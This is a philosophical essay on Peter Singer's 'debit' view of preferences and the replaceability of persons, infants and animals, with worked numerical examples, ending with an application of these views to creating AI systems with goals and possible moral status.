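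The reply settles the point about entitlement, but Narveson's main claim is that value always depends on someone's preferences. Singer leaves the case against that claim to Parfit, whose conclusion Singer had not fully accepted. In the preface to the third edition, Singer says he is more ready to entertain the idea of ethical truths independent of what anyone desires, "although not yet embrace" it. He was still undecided some time later, when he speculated about a form of consequentialism with more than one intrinsic value, according to Perry (2014) in *God, the Good, and Utilitarianism*.

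Singer may not need to win this argument to use the universes. His distinction concerns the preferences of the beings inside each universe, while Narveson is talking about the preferences of whoever compares the universes. A person could agree with Narveson that all value comes from preferences, prefer universes with more pleasure, and so rank the three as Singer does. But she could not tell someone who preferred the empty universe that he was mistaken, whereas Singer wants to reject Party & Go as wrong even if everyone alive is happy with it.

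### Trading one kind of value for another

If there is preference-independent value, Singer has to weigh it against the debits. He admits that this gives up one of the great advantages of single-value utilitarianism, which doesn't require deciding how much of one value is worth how much of another. When the two kinds of value conflict, he says, "it isn't easy to see how we are to proceed". The utilitarian philosopher R. G. Frey, who also took part in the online discussion, doubted that a theory based on pleasure could be consistently combined with one based on satisfying desires. He complained that Singer suggested the combination as a possibility without arguing for it.

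Some invented figures show how much the score depends on the missing rule. Let V be the preference-independent value in a universe and F, as before, the total strength of the preferences that end up frustrated. The last three columns give the score if one unit of V offsets one unit, a tenth of a unit, or a twentieth of a unit of F.

| Universe | V | F | V − F | V/10 − F | V/20 − F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
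| Peopled | 600 | 50 | 550 | 10 | −20 |
| Happy Sheep | 300 | 2 | 298 | 28 | 13 |
| Nonsentient | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the first rate, the people rank first and the sheep second. At a tenth, the people are still better than nothing but worse than the sheep. At a twentieth, we are back to thinking that it would be better if the people had never existed. Singer's judgement that the Peopled Universe is better than the Nonsentient Universe rules out the lowest rate for these figures, but we can't use it to choose between the other two. Parents also can't use it to work out how much happiness would make up for their child's likely disappointments.

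Singer argues in defence that every theory about decisions that affect who will exist has some implausible results, and that a theory with problems may still have fewer than its rivals. This defence is reasonable but limited. His combined view does improve on the plain ledger, because it allows a very good life to be worth creating.

Singer could avoid choosing a rate by giving preferences absolute priority, so that no amount of preference-independent value could make up for a frustrated preference. But as McMahan points out, every life contains some frustration, so this would lead back to antinatalism, the view that it is wrong to create anyone. There must therefore be some rate at which the good things in a life make up for its frustrated preferences. Singer then has to explain why the happiness in a new person's life can make up for her own frustrated preferences but not for those of someone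 killed to make room for her.

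## Whether the debit view shows that persons cannot be replaced

Singer's argument that persons are irreplaceable can be set out in four steps:

1. A person wants to go on living.
2. Killing her frustrates that want and leaves a debit.
3. Creating a new want and then satisfying it earns no credit.
4. So a new person's satisfied wants cannot make up for the killing.

Singer says that a self-aware being's death inflicts "a loss for which the birth of another is insufficient compensation". He once considered protecting persons with a special rule about whose good counts. According to Persson's *Peter Singer on Why Persons are Irreplaceable*, Singer dropped that idea in the second edition and relied on preference utilitarianism to distinguish persons from other beings.

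The argument doesn't establish the conclusion Singer wants, because step 4 concerns only the new person's wants and leaves out the preference-independent value in her life. To show that nothing about her life can make up for the killing, Singer has to add that this value can't make up for it either. The cellist case already raises a problem for step 3, and steps 1 and 2 have other difficulties.

### Who wants to go on living

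In *Intervju med Peter Singer*, recorded in Copenhagen in 1996, Ahlenius (1997) asked Singer whether a being must specifically want to go on living, given that great apes may not understand what life and death are. Singer answered that any preference a being has about its own future is enough, and that many animals probably don't know what it means to die.

This puts him close to Lori Gruen, who gave the example of the cow on her way to greener grass. In the National Humanities Center discussion of Singer's chapter, Gruen argued that any interest that lasts over time brings with it an interest in staying alive, because the animal has to live to satisfy it. Chickens gather material for a nest and choose where to build it. A puppy or a human infant wants someone to cuddle and care for it, so it has a derivative interest in continuing to exist. If Gruen is right, newborn infants and most farm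 animals are not merely conscious in the sense Singer's argument requires. Zuolo notes that in the second edition Singer was already willing to give chickens the benefit of the doubt, though probably not fish.

Singer replied to Gruen that these are differences of degree. Suppose a hen would have six more units of pleasure if she lived, killing her leaves a debit of one for the nest she was building, and one unit of pleasure offsets one unit of debit. (If she wanted the nest only for as long as she lived, there may be no debit.) Replacing her with an equally happy hen then leaves the total one unit lower than if she had lived, but replacing her with a slightly happier hen, who has eight units of pleasure, leaves it one unit higher. A person's death leaves a much larger debit, but we would do the same kind of sum. Differences of degree therefore affect how much better the replacement's life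 has to be, whereas a sharp line would make some beings replaceable and others not.

David Sztybel thought that even animals with no preferences about the future should be safe from replacement. A dog facing surgery doesn't understand what an anaesthetic is for, but we give it one because we can see what will happen to it. Sztybel argued that we should protect the dog's future happiness for the same reason. Singer answered that an animal cut without anaesthetic wants to escape the pain it feels at that moment, which requires no thought of the future. He doubted that a being without such thoughts has an interest in continuing to live, except in a sense in which a merely possible being would also have an interest in coming into existence. This seems hasty, because the dog already exists and, if it lives, the later pleasures will be its own.

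### What a death adds to the ledger

Step 2 requires a version of preference utilitarianism in which a preference can go unsatisfied without its owner knowing. Singer told Ahlenius that he had wavered over this version for years. He found it satisfying as a theory, but it seems to imply that we should satisfy the preferences of the dead. He had trouble accepting that this matters as much as satisfying the preferences of beings who will know about it. He said he had probably never been clear about which kind of preference utilitarianism he wanted to hold.

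His doubt matters because he needs the debit most when a killing is secret and painless. If a thwarted preference counts for less when the person who held it never learns it was thwarted, the debit from such a killing is smaller, and a replacement has less to make up for.

A killing also adds a debit only for preferences that would otherwise have been fulfilled. In a 2002 article that Zuolo quotes, the philosopher Suzanne Uniacke argued similarly that if killing is bad because it prevents preferences from being fulfilled, the strength of a preference counts against ending it only if that preference would have been fulfilled. Ending a preference that was going to be thwarted would even prevent something bad.

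Singer can't accept all of this, because he has to say that a dead person's frustrated wants stay in the ledger, but part of the problem remains. Suppose a composer of thirty has a wish to live and some realistic plans, with a combined strength of 20. She also has hopes of strength 40 that will fail whatever happens. If she lives to eighty, she will acquire further desires that leave a debit of 25. Sparing her therefore leaves a total debit of 65 (40 plus 25), while killing her leaves 60 (20 plus 40). On the plain ledger, it is slightly better to kill her, even if nobody replaces her. Singer can avoid this result by counting the happiness in the rest of her life, so he needs preference-independent value to explain what is wrong with killing her even when there is no replacement.

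### Where an outweighing credit could come from

Leslie Francis's objection that greater credits must be able to override debits applies directly to the gap after step 4. She saw no way to avoid this except to give debits absolute moral weight, which she found implausible. Singer agreed in the National Humanities Center discussion and said he was making only the more limited point that creating a being whose life is just as good does not balance killing a being with preferences about its future. He thought this was enough to defeat the replaceability argument as he understood it, but he granted that it does not rule out killing one being because another with "a much better life" will replace it.

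This is hard to reconcile with his reply to Mark Bernstein in the same post, where he says that satisfying a near copy's preferences would not compensate for thwarting Bernstein's. The two answers are consistent only if a "much better life" is better in some way other than containing more satisfied preferences. The credit must then come from the new person's happiness or from something else whose value doesn't depend on preferences. But in that case Singer has given up the extra premise he needed, and only the size of Anna's debit protects her from being replaced.

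### McMahan's dilemma

McMahan compares Singer's combined view to what Parfit called a "Two-Tier View". On such a view, we have reasons to satisfy preferences and weaker reasons to produce what is impersonally good, meaning good no matter whose life it occurs in. McMahan argues that this difference in strength is not enough to show that persons cannot be replaced. Singer thinks a new sheep's pleasure can make up for the pleasure a dead sheep loses. Persons' lives usually contain more happiness than sheep's, so creating a person must be a larger gain. If such gains weigh against frustrated preferences at all, enough of them will outweigh Anna's wish to live.

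To prevent this, preferences would need absolute priority, so that happiness mattered only when two options frustrated preferences equally. But that leads back to antinatalism, because every life contains some frustrated preferences.

Suppose Anna has preferences with a total strength of 100 units. If we spare her, she will satisfy all but five units and have 60 more units of happiness. If we kill her, all 100 units will go unsatisfied. Each person we could create in her place would have 60 units of happiness and leave a debit of five. The table shows the scores at three exchange rates between happiness and debits.

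| Debit offset by one unit of happiness | Create one person | Spare Anna | Kill Anna, create one | New people needed to outweigh sparing her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 55 | −45 | 3 |
| 1/10 | 1 | 1 | −99 | 102 |
| 1/20 | −2 | −2 | −102 | No number is enough |

At the first two rates, a single equally happy replacement falls short by 100 units, as Singer told Francis. But three replacements are enough at the first rate, and 102 at the second. One replacement would also be enough at the first rate if her life contained more than 160 units of happiness. At the lowest rate, no number of new people can outweigh the killing, but creating any of them is also wrong at that rate. If Singer's doubts about unnoticed frustration led him to halve the debit from Anna's death, two new people would be enough at the first rate.

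The one exception is a rate of one twelfth, at which a new person's 60 units of happiness exactly offset her debit of five. Creating her is then neutral, so no number of people like her makes up for killing Anna. But this depends on everyone having the same prospects. Creating someone a little happier would again leave a surplus, and creating enough people like him would outweigh the killing.

Singer might answer that happiness can make up for disappointment only within one life. A good holiday may make up for the traveller's own missed train, but not for a stranger's. On this rule, Ben's happiness could justify creating Ben without offsetting Anna's debit. But Singer needs happiness to count across lives when one pig replaces another. He would have to say that a new being's happiness can make up for the happiness a dead one loses, but never for anyone else's frustrated wants. Then no amount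 of happiness in future lambs could outweigh a villager's mild preference for a view without lambs.

Giving preferences even ordinary priority is also a problem for Singer's use of Parfit. Parfit thought the reason to give an existing person twenty more years is no stronger than the reason to create someone who will live twenty years longer than someone else would have. On Singer's combined view, the first reason is stronger if the existing person wants the extra years. McMahan points out that Singer therefore can't accept Parfit's judgement about such choices in general, even though Singer relies on it to support replaceability.

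### Killing to satisfy other people

An outweighing benefit could also come from people who already exist. R. G. Frey supposed that millions of people come to want your death intensely and want you to suffer first. He argued that if preference utilitarians count all desires, they may have a reason to kill you even though nobody replaces you. If a million people each wanted Anna dead with a strength of only one thousandth of a unit, satisfying those desires would remove a debit of 1,000 units, ten times the debit her death would leave.

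Singer accepted in the National Humanities Center discussion that at the most basic level all desires count, including the sadist's desire to torture. But he thought that victims suffer far more from torture than sadists suffer from going without it. We therefore make torture a crime and encourage people to find it repugnant, and after that we give sadistic desires no weight in everyday decisions. This is a sensible policy for a society, but it doesn't fully answer Frey. Singer compares one victim with one person who wants to hurt him, whereas Frey's case had millions on one side. A utilitarian also judges the policy by its consequences, and so has to consider a case in which breaking it would do more good.

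Zuolo makes both points, focusing on the second edition of *Practical Ethics*, which he treats as Singer's most coherent attempt at an argument from preferences. He objects that one person's death might be the only way to satisfy another's stronger preferences. This objection doesn't depend on replacement, so it would stand even if the debit view were correct. Calling Anna irreplaceable means that a new life does not make up for hers, which leaves open whether something else could justify killing her.

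Zuolo then turns to the hedonistic theory that Singer later defended with de Lazari-Radek, in which the protection comes from ordinary moral rules that strictly forbid killing. De Lazari-Radek and Singer also defend esoteric morality, the idea that it can be right to do something in secret that it would be wrong to do or recommend openly. Zuolo argues that they don't show that secret exceptions to the rule against killing would be rare. A killing that nobody ever discovers doesn't frighten anyone or weaken the rule. He concludes that neither of Singer's theories solves the old utilitarian problem of how to forbid killing people in secret.

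### Doing without the debit view

McMahan proposes counting satisfied preferences as a positive good, but only for those who exist or will exist anyway. Sparing Anna would then score 150: 95 for her satisfied preferences, minus 5 for her unsatisfied ones, plus 60 for her happiness. Killing her would score −100, plus 60 for each new person. At the one-for-one rate, it would take five new people, instead of three, to outweigh sparing her. At a rate of one tenth, it would take 33 instead of 102, because the new people's disappointments would no longer reduce what they add. A large enough number of new people would still outweigh sparing her, and McMahan says that on a purely utilitarian version even a large number of well-off animals could justify the killing.

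Singer's proposal offers a way out of the dilemma, though he doesn't pursue it. Because a new person's frustrated preferences would not count against creating her, he could give existing preferences absolute priority without making it wrong to have children. Then no number of happy new people could justify replacing Anna. But the same priority would apply to the climate case. People alive now want cheap energy, and most of the people who will suffer from it would exist only under Business As Usual. Only their suffering would count, not their frustrated preferences, and no amount of suffering could outweigh what the present generation wants. Singer could hardly accept this after using the case to reject the prior-existence view.

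McMahan's own explanation of why killing a person is worse than killing an infant starts from the strength of their present interests in future goods, not from preferences. He thinks this strength depends on how good the future good will be and on how closely the individual is psychologically connected to their future self who will receive it. Bernard Williams imagined a case in which someone will destroy all your memories, beliefs, desires and character traits over the next hour but leave you conscious, and you will then be tortured. You would still have reason to fear the torture, so McMahan concludes that bare continuity of consciousness matters somewhat. A conscious fetus has little more than this connection to its future, and a newborn has slightly more.

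If we multiply the two factors, a newborn with eighty good years ahead and a connection of 0.05 has an interest of four, and a woman of thirty with fifty good years ahead and a connection of 0.8 has an interest of forty. McMahan also thinks that the reason to satisfy an interest someone already has is stronger than the reason to produce the same good by creating someone new. So he allows that it can be right to end a pregnancy and conceive another child instead when the fetus has an incurable condition that would make the child's life short and hard. He holds that, to be consistent, we must say the same of a premature infant who is less developed than a late fetus.

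This is unusual, because according to Delon most authors either accept replaceability for both persons and non-persons or deny it for both. It also leaves McMahan with Singer's problem about numbers, since an interest of forty still counts for only forty. He gives this problem as one reason for rejecting every form of utilitarianism. He instead accepts a moral constraint against harming or killing people who have done nothing to make themselves liable to it. The constraint is stronger for beings with greater psychological capacities, so it protects Anna much more than it protects a hen, and perhaps does not protect a fetus at all.

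Such a constraint would forbid killing Anna to make room for three new people or for 102, whether or not their satisfied wants earned credit. McMahan does not think any constraint is absolute, so he accepts that replacing a person might be permissible in principle under extreme conditions. He thinks it may be enough that this is never permissible in practice. But Hart asked about utilitarians, who cannot adopt the constraint because it sometimes forbids killing one person even when the killing would have the best consequences.

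## How Singer's choice between the two views changed

Utilitarians can also try to protect Anna by restricting whose good counts. In the first edition of *Practical Ethics*, which appeared before Hart's challenge, Singer tentatively suggested applying the total view to merely conscious beings and the prior-existence view to persons. A new pig's pleasure could then make up for the pleasure lost when another pig died, but Ben's happiness could not make up for Anna's death, because Ben is a person who would exist only if someone killed her.

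### From two rules to one

This combination gives the answers Singer wanted about pigs and about Ben, but it has strange results in other cases. If the miserable child dies before she is two, she never becomes a person, so the total view applies and her pain is a reason not to conceive her. If she lives for several decades, she becomes a person, and the pain of her later years doesn't count in her parents' decision. The longer life of misery therefore seems no worse to create than the shorter one.

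The combination doesn't even fully protect Anna. Other persons could not replace her, but new sheep might, because they would be merely conscious and their pleasure would count. If she has sixty units of pleasure ahead of her, and her death would make room for a hundred sheep with one unit each, the combination implies that killing her is better by forty units. Singer could rank persons above sheep only by adding a further rule.

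Singer dropped the suggestion in the second edition (1993). *Peter Singer on Why Persons are Irreplaceable* quotes the preface, where he lists this as one of two significant changes in his underlying ethical views. He now thought preference utilitarianism drew a "sufficiently sharp distinction" between persons and other beings for one version of utilitarianism to cover them all, so he no longer needed to exclude possible persons from the count. In effect, this moved him towards the total view, with the debit view limiting what new people could contribute. His position now also depended on how sharp the distinction is, and by 2011 he was describing the distinction as a matter of degree.

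Singer's essay "Possible Preferences" was published in 1998 in a volume edited by Fehige and Wessels. The volume grew out of a June 1992 conference in Saarbrücken and Saarlouis, Germany, where most of the authors presented papers that they later revised. Even allowing for revision, the essay probably belongs with the second edition, published in 1993, rather than with the doubts Singer expressed in 2011. It is part of a symposium on preferences that will exist only if we act in a certain way. Singer refers to Hart in the essay, and Hare's reply follows it. McMahan contributed a paper on the ethics of killing, so his 2025 critique continues a discussion more than thirty years old.

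### An infant with haemophilia

The choice between the two views has its most controversial consequences in Singer's chapter on euthanasia. When an infant's life will be too miserable to be worth living, he thinks both views imply that it is better for the infant to die, unless the parents' feelings or other effects count heavily against it. He mentions children with spina bifida, some of whom have had forty major operations before their teens. The two views differ when a disability makes a life harder but still well worth living.

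Singer's example is a boy born with haemophilia, a condition in which even a slight injury can cause severe internal bleeding. Singer wrote in 1993 that people with haemophilia spent a lot of time in hospital and could not play most sports, but that most found life definitely worth living. Treatment has since improved, but the example requires only a life that is good and somewhat harder than most. The boy's mother planned to have two children and already had one when he was born. If he dies, she will have another child, who will probably not have haemophilia, but if he lives, caring for him will leave her unable to cope with a third.

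Suppose, as with the two women, that the harder life is worth fifty units and the easier one seventy. On the prior-existence view, killing the boy loses fifty units, and the other child does not count because she will exist only if he dies. On the total view, her seventy units outweigh his fifty, so it would be right to kill him if his death harms nobody else.

Singer knew that many readers would find this bizarre. In a passage reprinted online as *4.1 Singer on abortion, disability and replaceability* (2012), he replies that we already treat fetuses as replaceable. At one time doctors could tell a fetus's sex but not whether it had haemophilia, which (on his account) affects only males. Some women who carried the gene therefore aborted every male fetus, although on average half of them would have been healthy. Singer says the practice was widespread in many countries and caused no great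 outcry. Women who abort a fetus with Down's syndrome and then conceive again are likewise choosing one child instead of another. He sees no morally important difference between a fetus just before birth and a newborn, since neither is aware of itself as existing over time. He concludes that if we may replace fetuses, we may also replace newborns, and that parents might be allowed to decide this up to a week or a month after the birth.

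The argument shows that it is hard to accept replacement before birth and reject it afterwards, at least for someone who agrees with Singer about birth, but it doesn't show which of these two judgments we should change. The mother plans to have two children, but her case still isn't a same-number choice like that of the woman who could wait, because three children will have been born if the boy dies and only two if he lives. McMahan's objection to using Parfit's example to support replacement therefore applies here too.

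Another objection is that by replacing disabled infants, we tell disabled people that their lives are less worth living. Singer answers with the example of thalidomide, a drug that, taken during pregnancy, caused many children to be born without arms or legs. Nobody thinks the manufacturer should have left it on the market, he argues, so we must believe it is better to be born with limbs. He adds that this implies no disrespect for people without limbs, whose interests count as much as anyone's. But withdrawing thalidomide is like giving the pregnant woman her pill, because it gives the same child a better life. Someone can be glad that the drug is gone and still deny that a child it has already harmed may be replaced.

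On the debit view alone, and leaving aside what his parents want, the boy's painless death is better than his survival, even if nobody replaces him. He has no wishes about his future, so dying now would frustrate little beyond what he wants at that moment, whereas if he lives he will probably die with some wishes unsatisfied. The same reasoning applies to a healthy newborn. Only the happiness in the boy's future makes killing him a loss, and Singer then has to decide whether another child's happiness can make up for it.

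On the total view, adoption can change whether killing the boy is justified. If another couple is willing to raise him, his mother can have her next child while he lives. Singer points out that killing him would then destroy a good life with no compensating gain.

### A pleasantly kept animal

On the total view, breeding another pig can make up for killing one early. But if a farmer is about to retire and will not breed any more, nothing makes up for the years his last pig would lose, so he has a reason to let it live them out. On the prior-existence view, it makes no difference whether he plans to breed more pigs.

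The table shows how killing changes the total amount of good in each case, leaving out effects on everyone else.

| Killing | Total view | Prior-existence view |
|---|---|---|
| The boy, when the next child depends on his death | +20 | −50 |
| The boy, when another couple would adopt him | −50 | −50 |
| A pig at two, with four successors | 0 | −8 |
| A pig at two, when the farm is closing | −8 | −8 |

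The prior-existence view gives animals the stronger protection here, but taken strictly it has difficulty with factory farming, which Singer has spent much of his career opposing. Buying eggs today mostly affects how many hens farmers will hatch later. Those hens will exist only if people keep buying eggs, so on this view their misery does not count in the decision to buy. A farmer wrongs a hen by caging her once she exists, but the customer whose money led to her being hatched has done nothing directly wrong. The case of the miserable child raises the same problem, but factory farming involves far more lives.

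Singer has also changed his mind about Leslie Stephen's version of the argument. In the first edition of *Animal Liberation* (1975), he called it nonsense to think we can benefit an animal by bringing it into existence. He later became less sure. Most people would agree that conceiving a child whose life will be short and painful harms the child, and if creating someone can harm them, it is hard to see why it could never benefit them.

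The choice between the views also matters to people deciding whether to buy meat. When the philosopher Joel Marks complained that the chapter on killing animals was not practical enough, Singer replied that he had discussed these questions with people who worried about animals but were reluctant to give up meat. They were willing to look for farms with above-average standards and wanted to know whether buying from them was defensible. On the total view, it may be defensible if the farm meets the conditions of the replaceability argument.

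### The doubts of the third edition

In the preface to the third edition (2011), Singer wrote that the passages on whether a new being can compensate for a death had left him in the "greatest philosophical uncertainty". He could no longer say with any confidence that preference utilitarianism alone gave a satisfactory answer, and he called this reconsideration the most significant philosophical change in the book. In his 2025 foreword, he recalls that he began to doubt preference utilitarianism around the time his contract required him to deliver the third edition.

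In the text itself, Singer finds both views counterintuitive. He says the prior-existence view is "clearly not adequate" for some of the questions about who will exist, while the total view offers a consistent, if uncongenial, answer to problems that its critics have not solved. He doesn't adopt the total view as it stands, because he still wants to deny that persons are replaceable.

Singer's doubts did not change his practical conclusions about euthanasia and abortion, which he says in the same preface he still holds. Someone who can't choose between the two views can still be confident about an infant whose life will be nothing but misery, because the views agree on that case. The case for killing the boy with haemophilia, however, depends entirely on whether another child can make up for his death, so it is hard to be more confident about such a case than about the theory behind it. In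 his reply to Marks, Singer mentioned a case of this kind as an example of a decision that the theoretical question affects. In it, a couple with a severely disabled infant believe they can care for another child only if this one dies.

### After the turn to hedonistic utilitarianism

While writing *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014) with Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek, Singer became persuaded that hedonistic utilitarianism is the most defensible form of utilitarianism. He says this was linked to a change in his view of ethics itself. He had followed Hare in thinking that moral judgements are prescriptions we are prepared to apply to everyone. Hare tested such judgements by asking what we would want in other people's positions, which leads naturally to a theory about preferences. Once Singer came to believe that there are objective truths in ethics, he no longer had that reason to start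 from what people want.

McMahan, who had wondered where this left Singer on replaceability, found that the 2014 book deals with the problem in about three pages and calls the discussion "brief and inconclusive". Readers have nevertheless found support for the total view elsewhere in the book. In *Review of Katarzyna De Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer's The point of view*, Suikkanen (2014) takes the book's position to imply that we should bring vast numbers of happy people and animals into existence, even though this is counterintuitive.

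De Lazari-Radek and Singer also defend the total view against its best-known difficulty, Parfit's repugnant conclusion. On the total view, a small population of people with excellent lives is worse than some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living. They suggest that we can't really grasp such large numbers intuitively, including the difference between 100 million people and 10 billion. The philosopher Ole Martin Moen, in his *Book Review*, objects that this may be true but does little to make the conclusion easier to believe. His objection seems fair, because even someone who can't picture ten billion people can understand that each of them has a life barely worth living.

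None of this amounts to a firm choice, and the book also leaves the question open when it suggests giving possible lives ten per cent of the weight of existing ones. The suggestion comes from a passage on human extinction, which the web page *prior existence view* reproduces. De Lazari-Radek and Singer argue that reducing the risk of extinction would often be highly cost-effective even at the lower weight, because so many people will exist only if humanity survives. For example, a trillion people who would otherwise never live would count for as much as a hundred billion existing people.

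The same weight has a very different effect when there is only one possible person. The child who would replace the boy with haemophilia would have a life worth seventy units, which would count as seven, so killing the boy would be worse than sparing him by 43 units. Someone who hedges in this way would agree with the total view about extinction and with the prior-existence view about the boy.

McMahan argues that becoming a hedonist makes no difference to what Singer can consistently say about replacing persons. Whether a utilitarian must accept replacement depends on whether we have reasons to produce good by creating new beings, or only reasons to make things better for those who exist or will exist anyway. Hedonists and preference utilitarians can each give either answer. A hedonist who held the prior-existence view would deny that Ben's pleasure could make up for Anna's death. McMahan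 suspects that Singer assumes, as most people do, that hedonists must count everyone's pleasure, including that of beings they might create.

Singer's later writing fits McMahan's diagnosis. In *Animal Liberation Now* (2023), nine years after his book with de Lazari-Radek, he still says he is unsure whether it is good to create beings who will have happy lives, and whether this can justify killing them. If hedonism had settled the matter, he would have no reason to be unsure.

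However, McMahan says that the change makes no difference because he thinks the debit view had already failed. For anyone who gives the debit view some weight, the change weakened Singer's case against killing a person and replacing them. Anna had 60 units of happiness ahead of her. On the combined view of the third edition, if one unit of happiness offsets one unit of debit, a single replacement would need more than 160 units to make up for killing her. For a hedonist who holds the total view, 61 units would be enough, unless the killing had bad effects on other people.

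## What the debit view implies for creating AI systems with goals

Singer's ledger passages are about children and animals, not AI systems, so applying the ledger to AI systems is an inference from what he wrote. The inference is worth making because a developer decides both whether a new system will exist and much of what it will want, while parents have much less control over what their child will want.

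### Goals and preferences that matter

The debit view applies to a system only if it has preferences that matter morally, and pursuing a goal may not be enough to show this. A thermostat, for example, acts to restore its set temperature when someone opens a window. Tomasik is willing to give its "preference" some weight, but so little that he would rather thwart ten million thermostats than leave one mouse shivering for thirty seconds.

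Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that we can attribute preferences to a system simply because they help explain its behaviour. Digital minds clearly could have preferences in that sense, whether or not they are conscious, but that does not settle whether those preferences matter. Petersen (2007), in *The ethics of robot servitude*, thinks serious moral concern begins when a system is aware of its goals. He believes this requires an ability to learn, because a system that learns has to compare how it wants things to be with how it takes them to be.

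Singer's condition is stricter. If a being can't suffer or enjoy anything, he writes, "there is nothing to be taken into account". The philosopher Thomas Metzinger quotes this passage with approval. His *Artificial Suffering* (2021) argues that a system can suffer only if it is conscious, has a conscious model of itself, and has states it wants to end. It must also be unable to distance itself from those states, because it experiences them as plainly real and as its own. Metzinger doesn't claim that these conditions are sufficient, and he allows that a machine might register frustrated preferences without suffering.

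Singer can consistently hold that a being's wants count only if it can feel, and that a sleeping woman's death frustrates her wish to live, because the condition doesn't require the being to feel each frustration. If the wants of systems that feel nothing also count, such a system has no pleasure to offset the debit from its unsatisfied wants. Unless it has some other good that doesn't depend on preferences, its existence can at best be neutral in value.

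In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) presumed that the AI systems of the time lacked moral status and arguably lacked desires too. Systems have since become much better at pursuing long tasks, but as the thermostat example shows, that alone can't settle whether they have desires or moral status. One response is to act on small probabilities. According to *AI Welfare*, a survey of recent research, Moret proposes that a one-in-a-thousand probability is enough to extend moral consideration to a system.

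### A thousand copies

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to run 1,000 copies of a system whose preferences matter. Each copy will have preferences with a total strength of 100 units, with 95 satisfied and 5 frustrated, as with the happy child. The table leaves out effects on everyone else.

| View | One copy | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Total view (S − F) | 90 | 90,000 |
| Prior-existence view (S − F, only for those who exist anyway) | Not counted | 0 |
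| Debit view (−F) | −5 | −5,000 |

On the total view, the developer has a strong reason to run the copies, and to run more if there is room for them. On the debit view, the developer needs a reason from outside the copies' own lives, just as parents need a reason from outside their child's life to have the child. If each copy's work satisfies eight units of its users' existing preferences, the copies remove 8,000 units of debit and add 5,000, so on this view it is right to run them.

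If the copies' preferences have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of mattering, the expected scores fall to 90 on the total view and −5 on the debit view, the same as for one happy child. A small probability is little reassurance with software, because a developer who can run a thousand copies may soon be able to run a million.

It isn't obvious that each copy's unsatisfied preferences should count as a separate debit. Shulman and Bostrom note that an exact copy might be a new person or another instance of the same one. If the copies are all the same person, the total debit may be five units instead of 5,000. The copies may also all want the same thing. If the five frustrated units in each copy were a wish to see a particular theorem proved, a single proof would clear the whole debit.

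### Wants that are easy to satisfy

A developer could also try to avoid debits by choosing what the system wants. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a mind that prefers that there be at least fourteen stars, or that someone press a particular red button at least once. A mind whose preference about stars has a strength of 100 scores 100 on the total view as soon as it exists, and a million such minds score 100 million. Shulman and Bostrom describe several ways to create "super-beneficiaries", beings that turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than humans do, and one is to design minds with easily satisfied preferences.

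On the debit view, each of these minds has a net value of zero. There are plenty of stars, so the preference is never frustrated and the design avoids harm, but satisfying the preference adds no value. A developer who cared only about net value would have no reason to build even one.

Tomasik credits Lukas Gloor with an even purer example, in which we give everyone the additional preference that two plus two equal four. This improves the world with no downside if we value the state of having a satisfied preference, but it is irrelevant if we value whatever existing beings actually want, since it doesn't help anyone get what they already wanted. Tomasik is unsure whether creating a satisfied preference is good, and he notes that the second view leads towards Fehige's antifrustrationism.

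The arithmetic example supports Singer better than his own example of thirst does. We might refuse to be made thirsty because thirst is unpleasant, but wanting two and two to make four isn't unpleasant, and it still seems pointless to create that want.

A defender of the total view could reply that only reasonable preferences count. Some philosophers already exclude the wish of a man obsessed with counting the blades of grass on Princeton's lawns. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that this would help much, because a developer could give digital minds preferences much like human ones for love, knowledge and achievement, then satisfy them in virtual reality with few resources. The debit view avoids the problem without requiring a judgment about which preferences are reasonable. But it also assigns the same value, zero, to a mind that loves music and plays it for a thousand years and to a mind that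 is content with fourteen stars. McMahan's objection about good human lives would apply here too.

The total view and the debit view also disagree about how to share resources. Shulman and Bostrom consider giving 99.99 per cent of resources to super-beneficiaries and the rest to humans, who could still be very well off if digital minds made the world rich enough. On the total view, this is almost as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. On the debit view, there is no reason to set anything aside for creating them, although any that already existed with unsatisfied wants would have a claim. The mind that wants fourteen stars would have no claim, because it already has what it wants.

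### Goals that can and cannot be completed

Some goals have no definite point at which satisfying them cancels the debit. Tomasik imagines aliens whose overriding aim is to compute as many digits of pi as possible. Suppose two AI systems each have one preference, with a strength of 100. One wants to compute a billion digits, and the other wants to compute as many as it can. Both reach a billion before their hardware fails. This cancels the first system's debit, but the debit view has no rule for scoring the second, so its score depends on what we count as satisfying its preference.

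| Goal | How far the system satisfied it | Total view | Debit view |
|---|---|---|---|
| A billion digits | Fully | 100 | 0 |
| As many as it can | Fully, because it did all that its hardware allowed | 100 | 0 |
| As many as it can | By 90 per cent, because later digits matter less to it | 80 | −10 |
| As many as it can | Not at all, because there is always another digit | −100 | −100 |

If the system has a separate want for each digit, and all these wants are equally strong, the debit would have no limit however long the system ran, because there are infinitely many digits.

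Someone who accepted the debit view would therefore have a reason to give AI systems goals with a definite end. Once the system has its billion digits, giving it another achievable goal would be an improvement on the total view but no gain on the debit view. Shulman and Bostrom describe digital "super-achievers", which pursue ever more elaborate projects without tiring or losing concentration, as one way digital minds could have better lives than ours. On the debit view, each new project adds a preference that may go unsatisfied, and switching the system off will probably interrupt a project.

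Applied to AI systems, McMahan's reply about people who keep finding new ambitions would be that the projects may be good for the system that pursues them. That is plausible if the system enjoys its work, but much harder to explain if it feels nothing while working.

### Systems that will suffer

Now suppose that each of the 1,000 copies would suffer, with only 10 units of its preferences satisfied and 90 frustrated. Creating them scores −80,000 on the total view and −90,000 on the debit view. On the prior-existence view the copies do not count, so their suffering is not a direct reason against creating them. If the developer gains something and no existing being loses, creating them is better on this view than not creating them.

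Petersen says in *Designing People to Serve* that designing a person to lead a predictably miserable life would be wrong on just about any ethical view. The strict prior-existence view is an exception, as it was in the case of the miserable child.

The difference between the two views matters for proposals such as Metzinger's worldwide ban, until 2050, on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it. His main reason is that a few million people at most, many of them already alive, could be responsible for the suffering of a far larger number of machines. A supporter of the prior-existence view can't use this reason and could back the ban only because of risks to those who will exist anyway, such as the risk Metzinger raises that conscious machines might exclude humans from their moral community.

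Once the copies exist, the developer, like the miserable child's parents, has to relieve their suffering or end it. But software makes it easy to create and delete copies repeatedly. A developer could create a batch each morning and delete it as soon as the copies began to suffer, and on this view would do nothing directly wrong by creating the next batch.

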